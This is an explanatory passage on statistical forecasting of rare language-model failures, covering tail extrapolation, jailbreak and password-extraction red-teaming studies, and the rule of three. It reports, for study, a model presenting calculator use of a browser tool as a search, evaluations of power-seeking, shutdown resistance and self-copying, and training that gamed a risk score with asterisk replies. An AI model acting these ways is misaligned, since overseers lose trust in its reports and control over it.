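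Real harm has a ceiling, if only because the world has a finite amount to lose, so the true average loss is finite. But that average depends on where the ceiling is. If the chance of a loss above x million dollars is 1/x, which is a tail with ξ = 1, a ceiling of $1 billion gives an average loss of about $7.9 million, and a ceiling of $1 trillion gives about $14.8 million. A sample of ordinary losses contains almost no information about which ceiling is right.

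### Estimating the shape from language-model scores

A reliable estimate of ξ needs a lot of data. Its standard error is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses this standard result. For the fire insurer with 100 large claims, the standard error is 0.15, so a 95% interval for ξ runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. If σ stays at $1 million, the once-a-century claim is $13 million at the low end of that interval and $180 million at the high end.

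Zhou tested whether ξ adds useful information to the average and the expected shortfall when comparing language models. Four open models each completed 30,000 prompts from a toxicity dataset, and an automatic classifier scored each completion from 0 to 1. Fits to the highest 5% of scores gave values of ξ from 0.91 to 1.21. A value of 1 or more implies an infinite average, which is impossible for scores that cannot exceed 1.

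The fits were misleading because scores for clearly toxic text bunch up just below 1. Zhou refitted the scores on the logit scale, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no ceiling. For the highest 1% of scores, ξ was then between −0.18 and 0, which indicates a light tail.

Small samples also gave misleading results. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. In another comparison, two models seemed to have different tails at only one of five thresholds. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ takes at least 1,570 excesses per model, or about 31,400 prompts if the top 5% count as excesses. Overall, ξ did not distinguish any of the models, though only one pair had averages and expected shortfalls close enough for a fair comparison.

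The change of scale affects more than the fit, because ξ depends on the scale of measurement. If a score has an exponential tail with scale σ, and harm grows as the exponential of the score, then harm has a power-law tail with ξ = σ. Harm can therefore have a very heavy tail even when toxicity scores have a light one.

### Anthropic's forecast, step by step

Anthropic's method assumes that ξ is 0 on a particular scale and fits a straight line, instead of estimating ξ. It doesn't need any failures in the test because it uses the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled answer to a given query shows a specified unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 would almost always pass an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability of 0.0001 shows that it is riskier than a query with a probability of one in a billion.

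The procedure works as follows:

1. Draw m test queries from the same distribution as the deployment queries, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.37 has a score of 0, and smaller probabilities have negative scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and pair each with the logarithm of S, the share of queries that score at least as high. For the i-th highest, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from Anthropic's published graph that this share is i/(m + 1).
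4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, by ordinary least squares.
5. For a deployment of n queries, extend the line to the score that one query in n should reach, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The formula printed in Anthropic's paper has the wrong sign on b.)
6. Convert this score back to a probability, p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose, for simplicity, that the line is fitted to just two points. One query in 100 reaches a score of −2.0, and one in 1,000 reaches −1.5. The slope a is then −4.6 and b is −13.8, so the score rises by 0.5 each time the queries become ten times rarer.

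| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.5 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 0.066 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0 | 0.37 |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain no query that fails much more than 1% of the time. The line predicts that a deployment of 100,000 queries will contain a query that fails about 20% of the time.

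Anthropic uses the line to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in a deployment. In the example, the forecast for 100,000 queries is 0.19. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 0.5, the example line gives one query in 5.4 million. This forecast is very sensitive to the slope, and would be one in 46 million if the score rose by 0.4 instead of 0.5 for each tenfold increase in queries.

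Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

The chance of at least one bad output can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. In the example, the riskiest 1% of queries would produce between five and six bad outputs on average in a deployment of 100,000, so at least one is almost certain. About four-fifths of these outputs would come from queries with elicitation probabilities between 0.0006 and 0.066, so blocking the single worst query would barely reduce the total.

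### Why expect a straight line?

The line follows from the first theorem if the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution (ξ = 0). For large x, the chance that a Gumbel variable exceeds x is approximately e^(−(x − μ)/σ), so its logarithm is approximately a straight line in x. But the theorem also allows other values of ξ, for which the line would curve.

Anthropic chose the Gumbel case by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, in which a model's average loss on new text (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct words) falls as a power of the computing effort. Searching through more queries for the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the worst query might fall as a power of the number of queries. In the example, it falls by a factor of about 1.65 for each tenfold increase in queries. The analogy is suggestive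 but doesn't prove that the line is right, so the case for it depends mostly on whether its forecasts are accurate.

If ξ were estimated from only ten scores, its standard error would be about 0.3, and an extrapolation over several powers of ten would be almost worthless. Fixing ξ in advance makes the forecast much less noisy, but introduces a systematic error when the true tail curves.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

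The researchers compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten, so it extrapolates mainly from typical queries. Most of the errors in the table are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
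| Harmful information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

For the harmful-information tests, a Claude model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The main experiments measured the probability that the model under test would produce one specific harmful sentence, because calculating this takes only a single pass through the model. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each. The researchers repeatedly split the queries into a test set of 100 to 1,000 and a separate deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecast from the test set with the actual worst query in the deployment set.

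Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Anthropic reports 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The mean error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, and 72% of the errors were at most one, so the other 28% must have averaged more than three.

This is partly because many of the probabilities were tiny, and when a probability is tiny, a small change in the score multiplies or divides it by a large factor. Moving the score from −4.0 to −3.9 multiplies p by more than 100, while moving it from −0.5 to −0.4 raises p only from 0.19 to 0.22. An error of several powers of ten in a probability of 10⁻²⁰ makes no practical difference, so the average error of 1.7 probably makes the method look worse than it is for the risks that matter.

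Larger tests reduced the average error from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved. With 100 test queries and a deployment of 10,000 queries, the baseline was slightly better. This is expected in theory, because the top ten of 100 queries are a tenth of the sample and may not be far enough into the tail.

The straight-line forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Anthropic treats 50% as what an unbiased method would score. But the forecast estimates the level that one query in n exceeds, and the worst of n queries has about a 63% chance of exceeding that level, so even a perfect forecast would be too low more often than not. The method's bias towards overestimates is therefore larger than the comparison with 50% implies. Overestimates are safer for a release decision, though they can lead a developer to delay or restrict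 a model without good reason.

For behaviour frequency, the researchers used the probability of a key word in the harmful answer. They made forecasts only for thresholds so high that a typical test set would contain no query above them. The baseline's error rose from 3.3 to 4.0 as the test grew from 100 queries to 1,000, because the baseline assumes the wrong shape and more data can't correct that. Averaging the straight-line forecasts from many test sets roughly halved their error, to 0.4. A developer with only one test set can't average forecasts this way, and a developer with many could pool them into a larger test instead.

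For aggregate risk, the researchers simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000. The 1.3 in the table is for tests of 1,000 queries.

A specific sentence is a poor stand-in for harm, because a model can express the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error in forecasting the worst query's risk was 0.17 on a base-10 log scale, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of about 3. When the worst test query had a probability below 0.5 but the worst deployment query had a probability above 0.5, the forecast gave warning 75% of the time.

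### Forecasting misaligned actions

The second group of tests used ordinary instructions rather than attempts to extract dangerous information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. The researchers then gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned answer.

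The average absolute error in the forecast probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller when no test prompt had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. In those cases, the error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods performed about equally well. Anthropic also warns that answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

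The forecasts were immediately useful in automated red-teaming, where one model searches for queries that make another misbehave. With a fixed budget, a tester can generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecast chose the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often overall. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

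### From three powers of ten to six

All of these tests drew the test queries and the deployment queries from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't change their queries in response to the model's answers. Anthropic acknowledges both limits and hopes that past traffic or a small beta test will often be representative enough.

The experiments covered deployments at most three powers of ten larger than the test, because the researchers had to measure the actual results to check their forecasts. They suggest that the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph, but that seems optimistic. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six powers of ten, at least twice the distance they tested, and any error in the slope produces an error in the score that grows with the distance. They also found that the method's tendency to overestimate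 grew with the length of the forecast. They propose adding uncertainty estimates, checking the fit of the other extreme value distributions, and updating the forecast during deployment, when there are more data and the queries are real.

### Later work in 2026

Schwarzer and Niekum later tested the straight line on real user prompts marked as toxic, and it was too low for all eleven language models they tried.

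Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a more efficient method to estimate the probability of any harmful answer instead of one fixed harmful sentence. They took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests and used 30% of them to predict the worst-query risk in the rest. The predictions were close, but this is a much easier problem than forecasting a deployment, because the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the test set and a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides. The risk also depended heavily on wording. For one request, an innocent-looking paraphrase raised a model's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 0.19, so a test that contains one version of each request could miss most of the risk.

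A small test can also forecast the success of repeated attempts, rather than of new queries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the success probability of a single attempt with a beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. Its predictions from 100 samples of the success rate for attackers who try 1,000 times were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

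OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) addresses unrepresentative tests without extrapolating into the tail. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes the older model's last reply and has the new model write one instead. The rate of bad replies in this test is the forecast of the new model's rate in deployment. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour were off by a median factor of 1.5.

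In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search 21 times as often as forecast. Most of their largest errors appear to come from differences between the simulated and real environments, which can include how replies are generated as well as how tools behave. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model's rates in only 11 of the 20 categories, although it did better when rates changed substantially.

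OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial testing and targeted analysis for those. A developer could make the test queries more realistic by fitting Anthropic's line to replayed conversations, but would still have to assume that the line stays straight beyond the rarest query in the replay.

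## Why does the worst-case forecast sometimes come out too low?

In Anthropic's experiments, the straight-line forecast of the worst query was too high more often than too low, but Schwarzer and Niekum found the opposite on real toxic prompts. Their analysis of the forecast's error explains how the same method can produce both results.

### Two assumptions and three errors

The forecast depends on the tail being log-linear, meaning that above some level the score rises by a fixed amount each time queries become ten times rarer. It also depends on the test containing the kinds of query that will prove worst in deployment. Drawing test and deployment queries at random from the same pool doesn't guarantee this. If an unusual type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) makes up one query in 5,000, a test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none, while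 a deployment of 100,000 will contain about 20.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of the forecast into three main terms:

forecast score − actual worst score ≈ T + C − G

T is the noise from fitting a line to a few top scores, C comes from curvature in the tail, and G is the gap that results when the test is missing a rare, dangerous kind of query. The example from the previous section shows how large each can be. A test of 1,000 queries gave a line that rose by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in rarity, and the forecast elicitation probability for a deployment of 100,000 queries was 0.19.

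**Noise** can push a forecast either way, because only ten queries determine the line and another sample of 1,000 would have supplied a different ten. If the tail really is straight, the worst of 100,000 queries has an average score equivalent to a probability of 0.23. Schwarzer and Niekum's formulas give an average forecast equivalent to 0.35, and forecasts one standard deviation below and above that average are equivalent to about 0.10 and 0.63. With ten top scores, noise therefore raises the forecast on average.

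Two features of the method push its forecasts upward. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale the average rarity of that score is closer to one in 1,800. It also fits rarity as a function of score and then solves for the score, which gives a steeper rise than fitting the score directly. The resulting bias grows with the ratio of deployment size to test size, which probably explains why Anthropic's overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

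More data of the same kind reduces this error if the line is fitted to more top scores or doesn't have to extend as far. For an exactly straight tail and a deployment about eight times the size of the test, Schwarzer and Niekum calculated that the squared error, relative to the squared spread of the scores, fell from 0.74 with ten top scores to 0.16 with 50 and 0.06 with 200. Enlarging the test made almost no difference when the number of top scores and the ratio of deployment size to test size stayed the same.

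The forecast extends a straight line, so it comes out too low if the score rises faster beyond the test than within it. Suppose the score rises by 0.5 per tenfold increase in rarity within the test, but by 0.6 and then 0.7 over the next two tenfold increases. The level that one query in 100,000 exceeds is then 0.29, but the forecast is 0.19. If the rises shrink to 0.4 and 0.3 instead, the true level is 0.11 and the forecast is too high. A larger test helps because the line has less far to extend. In the first example, a test of 10,000 queries would give a forecast of about 0.26.

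**The test may lack a kind of query that appears in deployment.** Suppose the rare jailbreak succeeds 80% of the time. If the test contains no examples of it, the forecast stays at 0.19, while the worst query in deployment has at least a 0.80 probability of succeeding. This error can only make the forecast too low, and its size can't be estimated from the test scores.

More data fixes this only if the test becomes large enough to include the dangerous kind of jailbreak it missed. A test needs about 15,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, one or two of them among the top ten would tilt the line unpredictably. The line describes the dangerous kind reliably only when the test contains many more than ten examples of it, which would take well over 50,000 queries. A test that large is more than half the size of the deployment, so it leaves little to forecast.

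### Eleven models and real prompts

The evidence on natural prompts comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 distinct English prompts labeled toxic in the dataset and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with a word on a list of offensive terms. They tested six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted the line to the top ten of 44 prompts, forecast the worst prompt in larger sets of various sizes, and repeated this 200 times.

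For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, it was too low by a factor of between 5 (Gemma 3 1B) and 246 (Gemma 3 27B). This factor showed no consistent trend with model size. It was 55 for the smallest Gemma model and 19 for the largest Qwen model.

The paper also shows one case with a larger test, in which the line was fitted to the top 50 of 250 prompts. The riskiest of 2,050 deployment prompts had a probability of 0.032, but the forecast was about 0.0005, which is 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. Schwarzer and Niekum chose this set of prompts because its error was large. Over random splits of the same prompts, the root-mean-square error was 1.5 orders of magnitude.

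These results show that the forecast can fail badly on ordinary data, but not which error is responsible. The top ten of 44 prompts are nearly a quarter of the sample, so the line describes fairly typical toxic prompts, and curvature alone could make the forecast too low. Anthropic's method had also done poorly with small tests.

Schwarzer and Niekum's other measurements suggest that the forecast error depends heavily on test size. Using a similar score for the smallest Qwen3 model, they made forecasts for deployments ten times the size of the test. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000. One possible reason is that the scores approach a ceiling deep in the tail, where a straight line keeps rising, but they couldn't confirm this when they checked. A developer therefore can't assume that the method errs on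 the safe side, or correct it with a margin taken from a test of another size.

### The choices an actuary would face

An actuary fitting a tail to large claims faces the trade-off from the previous section, where a lower threshold reduces noise but worsens the approximation. Schwarzer and Niekum saw both effects on WildChat when they varied the number of top scores from ten to 500. For reply length, the forecasts were too high on average below about 80 scores and too low above that, as their theory of noise predicted. For a measure of how improbable the replies were, the forecasts were too high on average throughout, and the average error grew almost sixfold, which they attribute to curvature.

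Anthropic's rule always uses the ten highest scores, so the threshold rises as the test grows. Ten scores are the top 23% of 44 queries but the top 1% of 1,000. An actuary would usually try several thresholds and distrust a forecast that changed much between them. This check takes little extra work, and a developer could report its results along with the forecast.

The straight line fixes the shape of the tail, ξ, at 0, which makes the forecast too low if the scores follow a power law. The alternative is to estimate ξ, but ten scores are too few for a useful estimate. Estimating ξ makes sense for an insurer with hundreds of large claims, and perhaps for a developer with tens of thousands of test queries.

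A forecaster can also correct the upward bias from noise. Schwarzer and Niekum show that reading the line at a slightly less extreme point removes this bias exactly when the tail is straight. With the top ten scores from 44 queries and a deployment of 891 queries, the correction also cuts the mean squared error due to noise by about 30%. No forecast made from those ten scores could cut that error by much more than half if it shifts and scales as the scores do.

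None of these choices helps when the test is missing a kind of query that occurs in deployment. Adding a margin based on past errors, as an insurer might add a loading to a premium, doesn't help much either. Two tests can give the same forecast even though only one of the deployments contains the dangerous kind of query, and a correction that depends only on the forecast would be the same for both.

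### Winter floods and summer floods

In July 2021, a flood killed 134 people in the valley of the Ahr, a small river in western Germany. Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, examined how likely such a flood would have appeared beforehand under extreme value theory. They fitted a generalised extreme value distribution to the highest flow in each year from 1946 to 2019, then repeated the fit with estimates of five earlier floods, reconstructed from high-water marks.

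| | 1946–2019 only | With earlier floods |
|---|---|---|
| Shape parameter ξ | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 100-year flood | 227 m³/s | 315 m³/s |
| 1,000-year flood | 322 m³/s | 609 m³/s |
| Return period of the 2021 flood | Over 100 million years | 8,663 years |

The first distribution fitted the 74 years of measurements very well. But the river had flooded at about 1,090 m³/s in 1804, roughly as much as in 2021, and at about 500 m³/s in 1910. *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* (Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues, 2023) calls the 100-million-year figure very unrealistic. It also notes that the official estimate of the 100-year flood had left out both earlier floods because continuous records began only in 1946.

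Even the second distribution fitted the largest floods poorly, and its 90% interval for the return period ran from about 2,600 to 59,000 years. Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect that the record mixes floods with different causes. Most of the yearly maxima came in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1910 and 2021 came in summer. Unusual weather, or ground that sheds more of the rain, may produce a separate class of extreme floods. If so, a curve fitted mostly to winter floods gives little information about the worst summer flood, however well it fits. This explanation isn't proven, and the peak flow in 2021 is an estimate because the flood destroyed the gauge.

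Hydrologists can deal with mixed causes by estimating each type of flood separately and adding the rates. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula* treats each type as its own Poisson process. The 2025 paper's approach gives the following chance of at least one flood above a given level in a year:

P = 1 − e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂))

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the average yearly numbers of such floods of each type. If winter floods exceed a level once in 10,000 years and summer floods exceed it once in 200 years, the combined return period is about 196 years. The winter record hardly affects this result, even though it may supply most of the data.

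Fischer (2021), in *Comparison of annual maximum series and flood-type-differentiated mixture models*, points out that separate estimates for each flood type need more parameters, which can make the result less certain. She found them preferable when the types differ strongly or when there are many floods a year. Someone also has to classify the floods. *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments* (2021) states that the US federal guidelines require prior knowledge of what caused each one.

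AI evaluators have an advantage over hydrologists, because they can produce more examples of a dangerous kind of query once they know about it. In the jailbreak example, they could test 1,000 prompts of the rare type directly. That is far more than the 20 or so expected in a deployment of 100,000 queries, so they would not need to extrapolate for that type. They would still need a rough idea of how common it will be. A known jailbreak that happened not to appear in the random sample is the equivalent of the 1804 flood, and leaving it out of the forecast would repeat the mistake made on the Ahr. The estimate still doesn't cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

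### When deployment differs from the test

So far, we have assumed that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if they don't, the error gains another term, equal to the difference between the two distributions' scores at the rarity being forecast. This term can make the forecast too high or too low, and more test queries from the wrong distribution will not remove it.

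The test and deployment distributions can look similar overall and still differ greatly in the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two common measures of the difference between distributions can be arbitrarily small while the gap in the tail is arbitrarily large. Their construction takes the test distribution and moves two queries in every N to a much higher score, where N is the number of queries in the deployment. If N is a million, moving two in a million barely affects an overall comparison but determines the worst case.

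Under a stronger assumption, that queries above any high score are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the developer can allow for the shift by forecasting for a deployment ten times the real size. In the running example, this means reading the line at one query in a million instead of one in 100,000, which raises the forecast from 0.19 to 0.37. The higher forecast still doesn't allow for noise or curvature. The factor of ten is also hard to justify, because the developer can't determine it from the test alone. A later section covers how such shifts arise over time.

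A shift between the test prompts and the deployment prompts can make the forecast much too low. In one experiment, a small Qwen3 model had to keep a password secret. The researchers deliberately drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families. The root-mean-square forecast error rose from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

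### Training a model to fail predictably

An engineer can't change a river to suit a forecast, at least not easily, but a developer can retrain a model. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the straight line predicts its worst failures accurately. The procedure works as follows:

1. Collect many sets of queries, and split each at random into a small test set and a larger deployment set.
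2. Fit the line to the highest test scores, and forecast the highest deployment scores.
3. Calculate the squared errors, and adjust the model to reduce them.
4. Block the part of any adjustment that would work by raising a query's risk score, and penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.
5. Draw new splits and repeat.

The block is necessary because a model that fails often is easy to forecast. In an earlier version of the password experiment that didn't use the block, the average squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

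In the main password experiment, only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, produced by an automated search for text that would break the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the new method reduced the squared forecast error by an average factor of about 60, equivalent to a factor of about 8 in the error itself. Ordinary training to lower the risk, correcting the forecasts afterwards, and combining the two all reduced the squared error by factors below 6.

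The second experiment used a simulated agent that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. Training for forecastability reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training to improve the agent's performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after the researchers also corrected the forecasts, which raised its factor to 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training. The evidence that the method works better than ordinary safety training is therefore strong in the password game but modest in the grid.

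On the toxic WildChat prompts the gain was much smaller. There, Schwarzer and Niekum used a version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which nearly halves the error itself, and forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. Noise accounts for part of the difference. Even if training had made the tail perfectly straight, while keeping roughly the original spread of scores and making no prompt riskier, the squared error could have fallen by a factor of only about 6.

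Training that targets a score can go wrong, as an earlier attempt on the same kind of prompts shows. The models stopped giving usable answers, and most of their replies were strings of asterisks. Yet the forecast error fell by average factors of 5 to 326, depending on model size, and the measured risk of the worst prompt fell by dozens of orders of magnitude. The asterisks scored as low-risk because they don't begin with an offensive word. The penalty meant to preserve ordinary behaviour missed the damage because it checked the first token of the model's private reasoning, while the risk score measured the start of the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for their method.

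A model could also lower its score by failing in ways the score doesn't cover, such as revealing the password later in its reply. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a four-billion-parameter model before and after training. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, including 170 where it did so only after the first token. The trained model never revealed it. This is reassuring for the password game, where a leak is easy to recognise. The same check would be harder for harmful advice or sabotage, which can take many forms.

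The method also needs examples of the dangerous queries during training. Training worked about as well when the researchers repeated the experiment with a shift between attack families, but they had trained on samples of the same shift. Their new test sets contained only the kinds of queries used in training, and their models had at most eight billion parameters. The method could be useful to a developer who needs many forecasts from small tests and already knows the main types of attack. A model trained this way could still fail on a type of attack missing from both its training and the test, and the forecast would not reflect that risk.

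## What can be concluded when a test finds no failures, or almost none?

The forecasts in the last two sections start from the elicitation probability of each test query, but many safety tests record only whether the model passed or failed. A well-trained model may pass every time, yet its true failure rate could still be high enough to produce many failures in deployment.

### The rule of three

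Suppose a model fails on a share p of queries, and testers try n of them independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

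A thousand tests with no failures give a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. At that rate, ten million queries would produce about 30,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out that many failures. To bring the bound down to one in a hundred million, testers would need 300 million tests with no failures.

A few failures raise the bound, though less than one might expect.

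| Failures found | 95% upper bound | With 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.30% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.47% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.63% |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1.7% |

A developer who fixes the one failure needs a clean result on new queries to restore the bound of 3/n. Rerunning the same queries isn't enough, because the fix was aimed at one of them.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this reasoning to school maths problems that current models almost always solve. When a model made no mistakes in a million attempts, the paper gives its failure rate as between 0 and 5.3 in a million. The upper figure is 5.3 instead of 3 because it uses 99.5% confidence instead of 95%. On one type of problem, the small model gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061%. A test of 1,000 questions would average less than one failure for either model, so it would usually miss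 this more than twofold difference.

### What counts as a test?

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) sets out conditions from the older field of software reliability for this kind of calculation. The test tasks must be drawn independently from the tasks users will bring, the system must stay fixed and be reset between tasks, and the grader must recognise failures accurately. A test that breaks one of these conditions can provide much less evidence than its size suggests.

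Suppose testers collect 2,000 responses with no failures, 20 from each of 100 conversations. If a conversation tends to go wrong throughout or not at all, they have run only about 100 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.15%. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) may have the same problem. It reports no final failures in 604 cases and a bound of about 0.5%, but each case pairs a prompt with one of four language models. If every model received the same prompts, there were only 151 prompts, and if failures depend mostly on the prompt, the bound is closer to 2%.

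Grading errors also weaken the result. If a grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar allowance when they searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, the smallest rate they could expect to detect was about 20/n, or one in 35,000. The rule of three would have given one in 230,000.

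### The limits of testing for ultra-reliable software

Engineers who wrote software for aircraft faced the same problem decades ago. A common target for the most critical systems was at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for ten thousand copies running day and night.

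Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing alone could not establish the very low failure rates required of such software in any practical amount of time. They also rejected running several separately written programs together as a solution. Two programs that each fail on one input in 10,000 would fail together on only one in 100 million if their failures were independent. But showing that they are independent at that level would take about as many tests as measuring the joint failure rate directly.

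Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. The assessor's probability that it will run for another T hours without failing is

t / (t + T)

If an assessor starts without strong beliefs about a program and sees no failures, the odds are about even that it will survive a further period as long as the one already observed. For a language model, 1,000 clean queries would give about even odds that the next 1,000 are clean, and about a one in 10,000 chance that the next ten million are. An assessor who wants to claim much more than this has to start with strong beliefs about the program, and most of the confidence then comes from those beliefs.

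Fixing the bugs that testing uncovers may help less than it seems to. Zhao recounts a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of these faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

AI developers have a large advantage over aircraft engineers because short tests are cheap. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Google of around 10¹⁵ tokens (words or parts of words) processed by its Gemini models each month. If an answer has 500 tokens, 300 million answers come to 150 billion tokens, or about six minutes of that traffic. Finding 300 million realistic queries and grading the answers accurately would be much harder. The advantage disappears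 for agents that work on one task for a day, since 300 million such tasks would take more than 800,000 years of running time. Makers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty driving enough test miles, which a later section covers.

### Borrowing from earlier models

An insurer doesn't charge a small taxi company nothing in its second year because it had no claims in its first. It combines the company's own record with the record of similar companies. Credibility theory determines how much weight each should get, and the standard formula comes from the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann's *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967):

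estimate = Z × own average + (1 − Z) × group average, where Z = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of the company's own observations, and k is the ratio of two variances. The numerator is the variance of single observations around the company's true average, which mostly reflects luck. The denominator is the variance of the true averages across the group. The more alike the companies are, the larger k is, and the longer a company's own record must be before it gets much weight.

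Suppose a developer's earlier models failed on 2 in 1,000 test queries on average, and their true rates had a standard deviation of 1 in 1,000. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is about 0.002 and the variance between models is 0.000001, so k is 2,000. A new model then passes 1,000 tests without failing. Z is 1,000/3,000, or one-third, and the estimated failure rate is

⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × 0.002 = 0.0013

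The result is the same as if the developer had added 2,000 tests with four failures to the new model's record. After 10,000 tests without a failure, Z rises to 0.83 and the estimate falls to 0.33 failures per 1,000 tests.

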